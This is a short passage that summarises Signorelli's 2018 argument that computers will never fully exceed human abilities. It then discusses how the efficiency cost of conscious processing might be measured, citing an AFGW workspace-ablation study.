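In *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?*, Signorelli (2018) concludes that computers will never completely exceed human abilities, or that a machine that did so should no longer count as a computer. This conclusion comes partly from his definitions, which require a machine to match human autonomy, reproduction and morality, among other properties. A machine could therefore be far better than people at mathematics, medicine and engineering and still not exceed them in his sense.

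Signorelli left measuring the loss in efficiency as the next step in his research. This would require two versions of a machine that do the same tasks and differ only in whether they process information consciously. The AFGW researchers came close to this by switching off their model's workspace, but they measured accuracy, not speed. The theories in this section also disagree about whether a workspace would make a machine conscious.
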